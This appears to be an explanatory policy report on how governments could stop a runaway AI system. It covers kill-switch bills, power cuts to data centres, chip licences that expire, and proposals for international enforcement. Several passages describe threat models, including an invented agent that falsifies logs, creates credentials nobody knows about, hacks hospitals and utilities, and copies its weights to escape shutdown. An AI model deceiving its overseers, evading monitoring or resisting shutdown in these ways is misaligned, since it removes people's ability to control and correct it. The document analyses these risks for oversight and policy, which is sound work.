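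| Scheme | What stops | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NC12 (UK, proposed) | A data centre, or an AI system it makes available | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | No set time | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court for enforcement action |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US, proposed) | A large commercial AI system, partly or completely | Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | No set time | Request to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
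| California plan (proposed) | A dangerous model | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | Order takes effect at once | Court challenge, with possible suspension |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The model's availability in the EU | European Commission | A judgement that the measure is necessary and appropriate | No set time | EU courts |

All four depend on the company or data centre carrying out the order. NC12 comes closest to letting officials themselves turn off the machines, though the legal power to do so would not guarantee that they physically could.

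### Political misuse

A government with the power to switch off an AI company could use it to punish a critic or help a rival. American officials can already cut off models by other means. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to temporarily block access to new models from Anthropic. Supporters of a dedicated law can reply that it would at least set out the grounds for a shutdown order and let the company challenge it.

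The strength of that reply depends on how each law is drafted. California's plan has the strictest test, and a court could suspend the order. The AI Kill Switch Act would be easier for an ill-intentioned official to misuse, because it defines loss of control broadly and the company's first appeal goes to the same Secretary who gave the order. The British bill's existing powers to direct companies have a similar weakness. Clement-Jones proposed a separate amendment that would let companies appeal to a tribunal on the merits if a minister fined them for disobeying.

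Kennedy would leave the power to shut down with the companies. This removes the risk that a vindictive minister will misuse it, but the decision then rests with people who may lose a great deal of money by stopping. They may also misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

Officials might also refuse to use a power they have. WLRN reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A Secretary of Homeland Security serving under him might be slow to sign an order, and companies would know it. A state power such as California's provides a backup if the federal government won't act, but it also gives one more government a power it could misuse.

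### A target for hackers

A switch that can turn off a service used by millions of people is an attractive target for anyone who wants to cause an outage. An attacker could break into the shutdown system or forge an official order. A runaway AI might also try to disable the switch.

The proposals reduce this risk by having an official send the order and the company's staff carry it out, rather than letting the government shut systems down remotely. Staff could then check that the order was real. NC12's secure channel and regular exercises would help them do that quickly, though it would still take some time. Companies need internal shutdown tools whether or not a law requires them, so part of the risk exists already. A law that forced every company to use the same mechanism would add to it, because one flaw could then affect all of them.

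### Hospitals and businesses that depend on the model

When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act they almost certainly wouldn't, because of its $100 million and $500 million thresholds. But if the software relied on a large commercial model, it would stop working if that model were shut down. The doctors would then need another way to check prescriptions, even though the law placed no duty on them.

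The Act partly addresses this concern. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and companies might have to be ready to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. That would work only if the fault was confined to the newest model and the runaway system hadn't taken over the machines that ran both versions.

NC12 offers less protection. Its text does not require whoever orders a shutdown to use the mildest effective measure or to weigh the harm to other users, though the regulations could add both duties. The systems it covers include those that essential services rely on, so a shutdown could itself cause some of the disruption that the power is meant to prevent. A minister who knew this would probably hesitate, which would give the system more time to spread. The decision would be easier if hospitals had practised working without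 the model, but NC12's compulsory exercises are for data centres.

### A false sense of safety

Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a law may reassure people without covering the system that eventually causes the trouble, also applies to the newer proposals. One answer is to test the shutdown process before anyone needs it. A realistic exercise could have shown that OpenAI's July search would miss a saved version of its model. NC12's drills and California's required demonstration are therefore useful even if no official ever orders a shutdown, but much less so if they test only whether somebody answers the phone and not whether the company can find every copy of its model.

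Even with drills, a British order to a data centre could stop only the machines there, and a model served to British users from the United States would keep running. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers solve "half the problem" and that Britain should rely less on foreign technology companies. Civo would benefit from that, but he is right that emergency powers leave this gap. Miotti replies that Britain still needs to be able to stop an AI system on its own soil.

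An American order would reach much further because it would apply to the company. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't limit the order to machines in the United States, so a company would presumably also have to stop its model in its foreign data centres. That would extend American control to users abroad who have no vote on it. ITPro cites a survey by Proton, a technology company, in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services in this way.

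Rep. Ted Lieu argues that his bill is urgent because advanced closed-weight models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill suits closed-weight models well because one company controls every authorised copy and can obey an order to stop them. The order wouldn't reach copies on machines the developer doesn't control.

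## Cutting the electricity to a data centre in the United States

If a company won't or can't stop its own model, officials might try cutting off the electricity to the data centre where it runs. American officials could not do that quickly and lawfully today, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper led by Jeff Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University. The paper covers only US authority over the sites that serve American frontier models.

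A willing data centre owner can turn off its own machines without an order, and a government facing an obvious catastrophe might ignore the law. If nobody who controls the machines will act and the danger isn't obvious enough for officials to ignore the law, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown would be through the courts. They call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

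### A ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six levels. Cutting the power is the last level because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system from the network and revoke its credentials, voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | The agent holds accounts or keys that no human knows about |
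| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
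| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

A colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling to customers who install or lease the machines inside. The operator may know little about what those machines are doing.

Officials would cut the power only after earlier measures had failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is operating autonomously. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. The last is likely, since Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach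 to escalating a risk.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable hostile system would try to cause all four failures together, so it would not take a remarkable run of bad luck for them to coincide. By falsifying the monitoring data, for example, the system could leave the developer with no reason to act and officials with no evidence. The argument is sound for a system that is planning against its operators, but some of these failures can happen without such planning. On 27 June, for instance, OpenAI's staff had a genuine alert and still let the test continue.

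### An agent on rented machines

The white paper illustrates the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's closed-weight model for private use and fine-tunes it (trains it further) to carry out commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the machines it runs on, so the developer can't shut the agent down.

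Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. Meanwhile it gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

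Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware because they think a lawful power cut would be most wanted in that case. Officials might quickly disregard the legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency, while closing an account would probably be enough in a minor incident. The harm in the hypothetical case is serious, but a utility's lawyers would still ask which law allowed the utility to cut off a paying customer.

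Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves power shutdowns for much worse situations. He sorts responses into three classes of severity and puts shutting down critical power infrastructure in the highest, where a government accepts catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. The two views are compatible because the actions differ in scale. Gruetzemacher is writing about infrastructure that whole societies depend on, and warns that losing it could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. Disconnecting one colocation building would do far less damage, although its other tenants would also lose service.

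The invented case also exposes a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act. The mid-sized firm would probably fall below the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, and the original developer could receive an order it couldn't carry out. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. That is a little unfair to the federal bill, which would require companies to keep working shutdown tools, but it is a reasonable criticism where the developer's tools don't reach the machines.

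### Finding the right building

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. In practice, the agent has to be located first, because the utility needs to know which building to disconnect.

The sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Even the largest data centres are hard to track. A Harvard team spent two years analysing the electricity use of 403 very large American data centres, using data up to April 2025. By November 2026, more than twice as many were operating and another 2,000 were planned or under development, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S.* Gianluca Guidi, who led the study, said "the industry is growing faster than anyone can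 track it".

Even with a complete map of the buildings, investigators would need to connect the agent's activity to a customer account, and the account to particular machines. In the invented case, the billing relationship is genuine, so investigators could use the firm's lease to find a building. If the agent had also rented machines elsewhere under the same account, they would have to find those too before a power cut could stop it.

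### Two disturbances in Virginia

Data centres are designed to survive a power failure. POWER Magazine's *Keeping the Lights on When Power Demand Fluctuates* (2026) describes them switching quickly to their own emergency supply. Batteries supply power for the short time it takes to start the generators, usually diesel, which then run the site.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they were cut off from the grid. Two disturbances in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, fit that description. In July 2024 a transmission line fault caused data centres there to drop about 1,500 MW of demand almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, investigated and found that the sites' protective equipment had counted repeated voltage dips and switched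 the load to backup supplies, where it stayed until staff reconnected it by hand.

Much the same thing happened in July 2026 on twice the scale. A line fault in Ashburn prompted data centres to switch to emergency power, and demand on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts (3,000 MW), as pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, puts the time it took at seconds. (PJM is the organisation that runs the grid in Virginia and several other states.)

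These data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid, and nobody was trying to shut them down. The events are still good evidence about the first moments of a power cut, because backup systems took over at many sites at once. They are weaker evidence about the following days, when fuel and maintenance would begin to matter.

Backup power is a particular problem when cutting the grid supply is a last resort. Officials would need to do this mainly when the data centre's operator was unwilling, unreachable or compromised, since a cooperative operator could turn off the machines itself. In those cases, there may be nobody at the site who will turn off the generators. Police or technicians with a court order could enter and do it, but they could then switch off the computers directly.

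Cutting power to data centres can also endanger the grid. In May 2026 NERC issued a level-three alert, its most serious, about data centres and other large computing loads. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) explains that their demand can rise or vanish so abruptly that it risks cascading failures and widespread blackouts. Disconnecting one modest building shouldn't do that, but an order covering several of the largest sites would need planning with the grid operator, which would add to the delay. Savalia expects mandatory rules soon that would make data centres "ride through" brief disturbances and stay connected. These rules would protect the grid but wouldn't make a deliberate shutdown easier.

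### How long the generators would last

Fuel reserves differ between sites, so the following figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose a data centre draws 100 MW, including cooling, and stores 1.2 million litres of diesel. If its generators produce 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, they burn 25,000 litres an hour at full load:

*running time = 1,200,000 litres ÷ 25,000 litres per hour = 48 hours*

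The site could run longer if someone turned off unneeded machines. The table also shows how many 30,000-litre deliveries would keep it running indefinitely.

| Load after disconnection | Fuel burned per hour | Running time on stored fuel | Deliveries needed per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MW | 25,000 litres | 2 days | 20 |
| 50 MW | 12,500 litres | 4 days | 10 |
| 10 MW | 2,500 litres | 20 days | 2 |

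Officials who cut the grid supply to this site would therefore wait at least two days for the computers to stop, unless the generators failed or somebody turned them off. Those two days count towards the time needed to execute the decision in the earlier inequality, and the system could use them to copy its weights elsewhere. Cutting the network first would reduce that danger, but that is the fifth rung of the ladder, and officials could miss some of the network paths.

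The generators might fail before the fuel runs out. Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that rapid swings in the demand of AI machines are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems much sooner than expected. The strain is worst during training, when all the chips speed up and slow down together. A site that only serves models would probably strain its generators less, and officials couldn't count on a breakdown in either case.

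### Sites with their own power stations

Vincent (2026), in *Power First*, reports from an industry conference that on-site generation is becoming permanent infrastructure at some data centres, rather than a reserve. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The same article cites an estimate by Howden, an insurance broker, that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power from alternative sources to keep expanding at the current rate without using more of the grid.

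If the 100 MW site in the example ran on gas turbines fed by a pipeline, it would keep running after being disconnected from the grid for as long as the gas flowed and the turbines worked. Officials would have to cut off the gas, which involves a different supplier and different law. That could work faster than waiting for diesel tanks to empty, because a turbine with no stored fuel stops soon after its supply does. But many sites combine several power sources. Malik reports that xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has gas turbines and that it added batteries to smooth out power swings after the turbines developed cracks. (The source for this is one unnamed person, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, didn't respond to requests for comment.) A shutdown order that named only the electricity company would not cover power generated on the customer's own side of the connection, which the industry calls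 "behind the meter".

### Emergency powers made for shortages

Federal and state officials already have emergency powers over electricity. The best known, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity in wartime or when the Secretary finds that an emergency exists. The order can take effect without notice or a hearing, so the Secretary can act quickly.

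The section's purpose makes it hard to use against a data centre. The emergencies it lists include a sudden rise in demand and shortages of electricity, equipment or fuel. The list ends with "or other causes", and a government lawyer could argue that this covers a runaway AI. The lawyer would then have to explain how a power to order the supply of electricity allows the Secretary to deny it to one customer when there is plenty. The argument would be stronger if the AI were attacking the grid itself, as it might after breaking into utilities. Otherwise a court could easily reject it, and a utility might wait for the court's ruling before cutting the power.

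Federal emergency measures in 2026 were meant to take data centres off the grid while letting their computers keep running. During a heatwave in July, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators to leave residents more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October allowed large customers to be moved onto backup power if necessary to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

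Texas has gone further in preparing the physical means to cut power. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to sites that draw 75 MW or more. Those connected after the end of 2025 must have arrangements, including any necessary equipment, for curtailing their supply when the grid operator must cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. The law also provides for large customers to disclose their backup generators, and lets the grid operator call on them to use those generators or reduce their demand in an emergency.

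Texas legislators passed the law because they were worried about power shortages. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center treats this kind of intervention as a response to concerns about reliability and affordability. The law's purpose doesn't make an AI's behaviour a reason to disconnect a site that the grid can comfortably supply. A customer that switches to its own generators also relieves the grid, even if all its chips keep running. The law might not apply to a mid-sized firm renting part of a smaller building.

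Without specific legal authority to cut the electricity, an official would have to persuade a utility to do it or a judge to order it. State regulators generally set the rules for when utilities may disconnect retail customers, for reasons such as unpaid bills or unsafe equipment. A utility that went beyond those rules at an official's request could be sued. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. The government would still need a legal claim and evidence to support it, and in the invented case there would be no sign of a problem in the firm's logs.

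### If the agent can move first

Colgan and colleagues state in a footnote that their analysis covers only agents that couldn't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent can start running on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they say, cutting the power is unlikely to work. They add that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device.

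How much this weakens the case for a power cut depends on what has to move. The program that directs an agent can be small enough to run on an ordinary computer while sending requests to a model in a distant data centre. Cutting power to that computer would achieve little, but cutting power to the data centre could stop the agent until it found another model to use. A large model is much harder to move. A power cut is therefore most likely to work against an agent that depends on a large model running at one or two known sites. Once copies are running around the world, cutting power in the United States would not stop them all.

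Gruetzemacher points out that even after a successful power cut, an adversarial system may have left dormant copies on other devices, or may start again when the power returns. He therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone relaxes the containment. For a data centre, that means somebody has to examine and clean the disks before the site reopens, while tenants who had no part in the incident press for their service back.

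### What energy regulation could still do

Energy regulators have more influence before a data centre opens than during an emergency. A large site usually needs a grid connection, and the utility can attach conditions to it. Regulators could ask who will use the computers, what power the site can generate itself, and which of its customers, such as hospitals, couldn't safely lose service. They could also require updates when the answers changed. Officials would then know in a crisis which buildings mattered and what harm a shutdown would do.

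There is precedent for an electricity company asking what a customer's computers do. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's electricity company, has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency mining. If a customer requested a connection for another purpose and Hydro-Québec finds within five years that the site is mining, different cost obligations apply. AI would be harder to classify this way, because the same chips can run a harmless chatbot or a dangerous agent, and the company that owns the building may not know which is running. Disclosure rules would have to cover the tenants to help in a case like the mid-sized firm's.

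Regulators could also require a physical means of stopping a data centre's on-site generation along with its grid supply. Gruetzemacher recommends human-controlled rapid shutdown for energy infrastructure, and compares automatic circuit-breakers for accidental incidents to the systems that halt stock markets or nuclear reactors. Separating essential customers from the rest in advance would limit the harm, and he argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they know the harm will be manageable. Texas's requirements are a useful start on the equipment, and a legislature could more easily add a new legal trigger to them than build the whole arrangement during an emergency.

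Owners would have good reason to object, since they buy backup generators so that nobody else can stop their computers, deliberately or by mistake. A switch that overrides the generators would also give hackers another target. Developers could avoid strict rules by building off the grid, dividing their computing among smaller sites or moving abroad. Current energy policy also often makes data centres harder to turn off from outside. Ireland, for example, requires new data centres to provide dispatchable generation (power that can be turned on when needed) as a condition of connecting to the grid. This protects other electricity customers, but a data centre with that generation on site could keep running after its grid supply was cut.

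Congress is already debating how to regulate data centres' electricity, mostly because of household bills. The Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026 passed the House but stalled in the Senate. In *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy and Klaus list several unresolved questions, including how to treat sites that generate their own power but stay connected to the grid. Disconnecting such a site from the grid would leave its computers running, so any rules Congress writes for these sites would be a natural place to require operators to shut down on-site generation on a lawful order.

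## Chips that stop unless they are regularly re-authorised

If a data centre's chips needed regular permission to work, withholding that permission would stop them even if the site had its own generators and gas turbines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, outlined such a scheme in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on speeding up defensive technologies without concentrating power. Industrial AI hardware would contain a secure component that let it run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military affiliation.

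This "soft pause" is meant to allow the world's available compute to be cut by roughly 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare. Buterin would support it only if he were convinced that legal liability for companies and users was not enough. He leaves out consumer hardware. If the cut had applied to the 20.2 million H100 equivalents that existed in March 2026, a 90% reduction would have left about 2 million, or three times the capacity of the New Carlisle site. A 99% reduction would have left less than a third of that site's capacity.

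Buterin hasn't changed his mind since. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on large AI data centres in late 2025, Buterin replied that emergency controls on compute should come first, according to Inshorts' *Vitalik Buterin rejects Sanders' call to pause AI data centres*.

### How an expiring licence works

The obvious design would be a chip that switches off when it receives a signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects this because nobody can reliably send a signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and offline. He proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the machine when permission fails to arrive. It works in four steps:

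1. A secure component in the chip generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends that number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. If the authoriser agrees to continued use, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends the licence back.
3. The component checks the signature against a public key built into the chip. A valid licence increases the chip's usage allowance.
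4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the component blocks something the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data.

The random number is new each time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The public key can check licences but can't produce them, so a thief who takes the chip apart can't use the key to forge one. The scheme can work in a data centre with no internet connection, because the owner could carry the numbers and licences on a storage device.

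Buterin's signatures would instead be the same for every chip, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all the others. He wants this to stop governments from quietly exempting their armed forces. But the signatories also couldn't stop a single data centre, whereas Petrie's authoriser could. A shared signature also needs some other protection against reuse, such as a reliable clock in each chip, and Buterin doesn't describe one.

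A clock would also matter because Petrie's allowance counts operations rather than days. A licence meant to cover a week at full speed would last two weeks at half speed, so the authoriser would know how much computation the chip could still do, but not exactly when it would stop.

The research designs differ mainly in how hard the mechanism would be to remove. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes the design that is probably quickest to introduce. It uses firmware, the basic software built into a device, and might work within a year on existing chips that have certain common security features, as the H100 appears to. But someone with physical access to the chip could attack the mechanism.

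Petrie's later design is meant to resist such attacks, even by a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. It scatters thousands of independent security blocks across each chip, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would therefore take up little of the chip's area, but Petrie admits that they could complicate its physical design and that the major chip designers would have to do much of the work.

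Other researchers have proposed variants. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords for a set amount of computation, after which the chip could slow down instead of stopping. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose using licences as a worldwide "pause button". Petrie cites earlier work on governable chips by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, and by a RAND team. He also cites flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design he wrote with Aarne and others that could require several parties to approve a chip's use.

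### Agreeing to continue

Cutting the power or enforcing a shutdown law requires somebody to gather evidence and order a stop. Chips with expiring licences stop by default unless the signatories agree to renew them. If officials spend two weeks arguing about who has the authority to act, and nobody signs in the meantime, the chips stop when their licences expire, even if the officials are still arguing.

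Suppose all chips need a new permit at the same moment each week. If the signatories decide to shut the chips down just after a renewal, the chips run for another seven days. If the decision is equally likely to come at any point in the week, the average wait is three and a half days.

That is slower than Hugging Face's response in July, and a system might copy its weights well before the chips stopped. But sending a copy to another data centre would not help if the chips there depended on the same signatures, because they would stop at the same time. To survive, the system would have to find enough chips outside the scheme before the permits ran out. Licensing could therefore work against a system that had already spread, as long as the scheme covered nearly all the places it could spread to.

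Shorter permits would make the chips stop sooner. In one calculation Petrie assumes two permits a day, which would cut the longest delay to 12 hours and the average to six. Elsewhere he recommends permits that last for days, so that operators can restore a broken connection before their chips stop. These aims conflict, because longer permits would also give a runaway system more time to operate.

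Changing the default doesn't help people notice the danger. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June would presumably have renewed a permit too. Signatories would renew the permits every week, usually with nothing wrong, and could easily come to treat renewal as a formality. Refusing would stop most of the world's AI, including services in their own countries, so they would face enormous pressure to sign once more and wait for better evidence. But withholding a signature is much less hostile than bombing a foreign building, and the harm would be shared among states.

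### How long it would take to cover the world's chips

If only new chips carried the mechanism, it would at first cover very little. Suppose the world's stock of computing power doubles every year and no chips retire. After one year half the stock is new, and after two years three quarters of it is. In general:

*share covered = 1 − 2^(−time elapsed ÷ doubling time)*

The yearly doubling is an assumption, and real growth may be a little faster. Petrie cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of existing Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. The table applies that rate to the whole world, which assumes that the rate continues and that other makers' chips keep pace.

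| Time since the first licensed chips | Covered if the stock doubles every 12 months | Covered if it doubles every 10 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 50% | 56% |
| 2 years | 75% | 81% |
| 3 years | 88% | 92% |

At the faster rate, the scheme would cover 90% of the stock (the bottom of Buterin's range) after about two years and nine months, and 99% after five and a half years. Both periods start when the first licensed chips go on sale, and Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture.

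These percentages overstate the scheme's effect, because the amount of unlicensed computing power doesn't shrink. If every chip sold after March 2026 had carried the mechanism, a stop at 90% coverage would still have left the older chips running, with as much computing power as the whole world had in March 2026. Such a stop might prevent the training of a much larger model, but it would do little against a runaway system that could run on the older chips.

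Retiring old chips or updating their firmware would help. An update like Petrie's 2024 design could in principle add the re-authorisation mechanism to chips that companies already own, but the owners would have to install it, and those with something to hide would be least likely to do so. Manufacturers in countries outside the agreement could also keep selling chips without the mechanism.

Buterin calls the hardware pause a temporary stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. If so, the scheme would reach 99% coverage at about the time dangerous models no longer needed the chips it covered. Models that already run on a few ordinary chips would fall outside the scheme from the start.

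### Nvidia's objection

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that putting a kill switch in a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it would create a permanent flaw that the user could not control. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's chips are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, so an attacker who took control of the switch could harm people who had nothing to do with advanced AI.

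Reber cites the Clipper chip as a precedent, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Reber argues that government access undermined users' confidence.

The comparison is fair in one respect, since both schemes depend on centrally held keys. But much of Reber's argument concerns hidden controls that work without the user's knowledge, and a licence could be public, with terms every buyer knew in advance. Buterin's exemption for consumer hardware would also cover Reber's game consoles and, if regulators defined it carefully, his hospital scanners. The owner would still be paying for a chip that somebody else could stop, and no technical design can remove that part of the objection.

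Petrie's thousands of blocks make it hard to bypass the mechanism on a chip, but they don't protect the authoriser's secret key. An attacker who stole the key could issue unlimited licences and keep a runaway system going. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to use the key together, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one theft doesn't unlock them all. Separate keys don't fit well with Buterin's plan, because anyone who can sign for each batch separately can also exempt one.

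### Who would hold the keys

Because the scheme requires all three signatures, anyone who wanted to keep the chips running improperly would need every body's key. But any one body could stop the world's industrial AI hardware by refusing to sign, and a hacker could do the same by disabling one body's signing system.

Requiring all three bodies to sign could make the system fragile. If each independently failed to sign on time in one week out of a thousand, to take an invented figure, the chance of an accidental worldwide stop would be about one in seven each year. If two signatures were enough, the chance would fall to about one in 6,400, but two complacent bodies could then keep the chips running even if the third had noticed the danger and refused to sign.

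Buterin doesn't name the three bodies, and Petrie leaves the question of who decides outside his paper. Who decides would probably be the hardest part for governments to accept. China's internet regulator has summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports. Nvidia denied that they did. A government that suspects American chips contain a hidden off switch is unlikely to buy chips with a declared one unless it has a say in how others use the switch. The United States would be just as wary of letting a foreign body stop its own chips. An agreement on who holds the keys would therefore raise many of the same problems as a treaty limiting the size of chip clusters.

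### What US chip-security law would require

The bill before Congress that comes closest to chip licensing is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop advanced AI chips from being smuggled into China. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

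The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

Neither of those would stop a chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, but no shut-off. An earlier draft of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), stated that nothing in the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch". This wording shows that the drafters wanted to reassure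 companies that the bill did not require kill switches, though it would not have banned them.

Even requirements to track chips have met resistance. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could weaken the chips' security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the checks protect privacy and would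 let American companies export more chips.

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. Knowing where chips are would help officials find the right building in an emergency. A licensing scheme would need similar records so that inspectors could check whether anyone had tampered with the chips' licensing mechanism.

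## Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal and the treaty drafts that followed

A chip-licensing scheme can stop chips only in countries that adopt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has proposed that if a country stays outside an agreement to halt AI development, governments should, as a last resort, destroy its data centre from the air.

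Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, an article for TIME magazine, dismissed a six-month pause in AI development as far too short. He thought that learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He called instead for:

- an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces
- the shutdown of all large clusters of GPUs, the type of chip most widely used for AI
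- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, which governments would lower as training methods became more efficient
- tracking of every GPU sold.

Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

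A "rogue datacenter" in this sense is a building that breaks the ban, even if no AI has escaped from it. The strike would come before a dangerous system existed, so it would need to hit only the training site, not every copy of a finished model.

### Government force, not private attacks

Some readers took the article as a call for violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky complains that opponents misquote him as wanting people to bomb or even "nuke" data centres. He says he meant that governments should defend a ban that was already working, using a conventional missile if diplomacy failed. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the target.

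Yudkowsky rejects private attacks for two reasons. First, people can learn what a law requires and avoid its penalties, but they can't predict or avoid a stranger with a bomb. Second, private attacks wouldn't work. If somebody ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought. If a researcher died before making a discovery, someone else would make a different one a few months later, and AI would keep advancing.

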